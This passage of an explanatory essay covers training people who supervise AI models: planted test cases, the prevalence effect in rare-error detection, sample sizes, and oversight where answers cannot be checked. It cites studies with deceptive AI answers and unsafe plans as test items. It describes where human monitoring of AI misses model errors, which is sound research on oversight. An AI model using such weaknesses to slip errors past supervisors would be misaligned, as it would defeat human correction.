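The two faults need different feedback. A better overall accuracy figure might persuade radiologists to give the AI more weight, but it would not show them the overlap. To see that, they would need results sorted by both judgements, such as "when you said 60% and the AI said 40%, the condition was present in 45% of patients". The experiment did not test such feedback, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues leave training to future work. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

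Successful training could be very valuable. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, the best policy would leave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would send many more cases to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

### Planting cases with known answers

An employer can create outcome feedback by mixing test cases with known answers into ordinary work. DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, does this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on the platform in which 290 people looked for blasts among white blood cells.

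A third of the images were test cases, and annotators saw the correct answer after each one. The other two thirds were the actual work, on which annotators got no feedback, and 20% of these images were blasts in every condition. The experimenters varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the test cases, and whether annotators gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

When positives are rare, people tend to say "no" too often and miss them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When 20% of the cells used for feedback were blasts, individual annotators missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although blasts were no more common in the unlabelled work.

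Balanced feedback therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of errors. When 20% of cells are blasts, there are four harmless cells for every blast, so the miss rate has to fall by four points to offset each one-point rise in false alarms. The change is worthwhile mainly where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The prizes may also partly explain the change, because the test cases determined the rankings, and answering "blast" more often improves a score when half of the cases are blasts.

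#### Recalibrating individuals and crowds

Epping and colleagues also used the test cases to correct the stated probabilities by fitting the linear-in-log-odds curve to each annotator. They then averaged nine annotators' corrected probabilities for each image and fitted a second curve to the averages. The table gives results for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
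|---|---|---|
| One annotator, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One annotator, corrected individually | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine individually corrected probabilities, averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same averages after the second correction | about 9% | about 3% |

Individual correction made the misses worse. An annotator who completed the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 test cases, only about 13 of them blasts, which is very little data for fitting a curve.

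The second correction worked because the averages were informative but much too low. Of the images with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% were blasts. Suppose each annotator detects 40% of blasts and mistakes 3% of other cells for blasts, as in the second row. If their errors were independent, an image that only three of nine annotators called a blast would have a 97% chance of being one, yet a majority vote would reject it.

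In both feedback conditions, the second correction gave the lowest expected calibration error, and averaging the individually corrected probabilities gave the highest. The ranking was the same for neural networks trained on the labels. This kind of correction improves the labels but does not train the annotators.

These annotators were judging cells, not a model's predictions, but someone who supervises an accurate model is also looking for something rare, its errors, so the prevalence effect probably applies there too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the same concern about people who audit AI systems, because nearly everything they see will be fine.

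### How many test cases a supervisor needs

If a model is right on 90% of cases, its measured accuracy on *n* randomly chosen test cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*). With 100 cases this is 3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually be within about 6 points of the true figure. Halving that margin takes about 400 cases.

A supervisor who wants to learn what the errors look like has to see some, and with an accurate model this takes far longer.

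| Model's error rate | Chance of seeing no error in 100 cases | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Cases for an average of 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 29 | 200 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | 20,000 |

A supervisor who sees no errors in 100 cases can rule out only error rates above about 3%. Twenty errors is a rough minimum for noticing a pattern. If half of the model's errors involve blurred images, a supervisor who has seen 20 errors can estimate that share to within about 22 percentage points.

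A few hundred random cases are therefore enough to teach a supervisor how much to rely in general on a model that is often wrong. But if the model errs on only 1% of cases and the supervisor checks 20 test cases a week, it will take about two years to encounter 20 errors. The trainer should then collect the model's known errors and include many more of them in the test cases than would occur naturally.

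Over-sampling makes the model look much worse than it is. To correct this, let *s* be the share of failures among the test cases and *e* the model's true error rate. For any type of case,

$$\text{odds of error at work}=\text{odds of error in the test set}\times\frac{e/(1-e)}{s/(1-s)}.$$

If the test set contains 50 failures and 50 successes from a model with a true error rate of 1%, the last factor is 1/99.

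| Image | Failures in the test set | Successes in the test set | Error rate in the test set | Error rate at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30 | 10 | 75% | 2.9% |
| Clear | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0.5% |

Supervisors correctly learn from the test set that blurred images are riskier. But a supervisor who took its 75% figure literally would overrule the model on blurred images, where the model is right 97% of the time. The formula assumes that the planted failures are a random sample of the model's failures and the planted successes are a random sample of its successes. If the trainer picks the most striking failures, the corrected figures will be wrong.

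Supervisors are unlikely to make this correction on their own, since the annotators' answers on unlabelled images shifted with the mix of test cases. If supervisors state probabilities, a program can make the correction for them, because it only requires lowering the intercept of the log-odds curve, here by 4.6. Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of test cases, one that matches the real mix for measuring performance and another with a deliberately chosen mix for feedback. A trainer could show supervisors the true error rate from the first set while they practise on failures from the second.

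### When nobody can check the answer

Planted cases require somebody to know the answers. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026) discusses people who supervise AI systems on work beyond their own expertise. It lists five bottlenecks: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and too little expertise to verify the work.

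Waiting for mistakes to be discovered may not improve people's judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that science has often corrected poor judgement by testing and revising ideas, but this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In AI safety research, an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

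The Institute's research agenda suggests several ways to get better judgements from people who know less than the model. People could state their confidence, so that more confident answers count for more. They could also pool their answers, discuss them, question the model, or watch one copy of the model criticise another's argument. None of these methods supplies the missing correct answers. Weighting by confidence helps only if confident people are more often right, and this can only be checked on questions with known answers.

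Pooling people's answers fails when they share a bias. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts, and on average they missed 51% of them. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote raised the miss rate further.

Feedback could instead come from similar tasks whose answers are known but hidden from the supervisor. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 such items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers, and collected judgements from 416 people. Unaided groups of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

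| Groups of three people | Unaided | With Sonnet's suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the groups corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With another form of help, from Google's Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but correct answers on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the change. As with the medical students who saw explanations, overall accuracy can hide a decline in catching errors, so supervisors need a separate score for the cases the model got wrong.

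Such scores apply to work that can't be checked only if the model fails there in similar ways. An employer could partly test this by planting known flaws in that work. A reviewer who misses many of them is unreliable, but even one who finds them all may miss flaws that no one knows how to plant.
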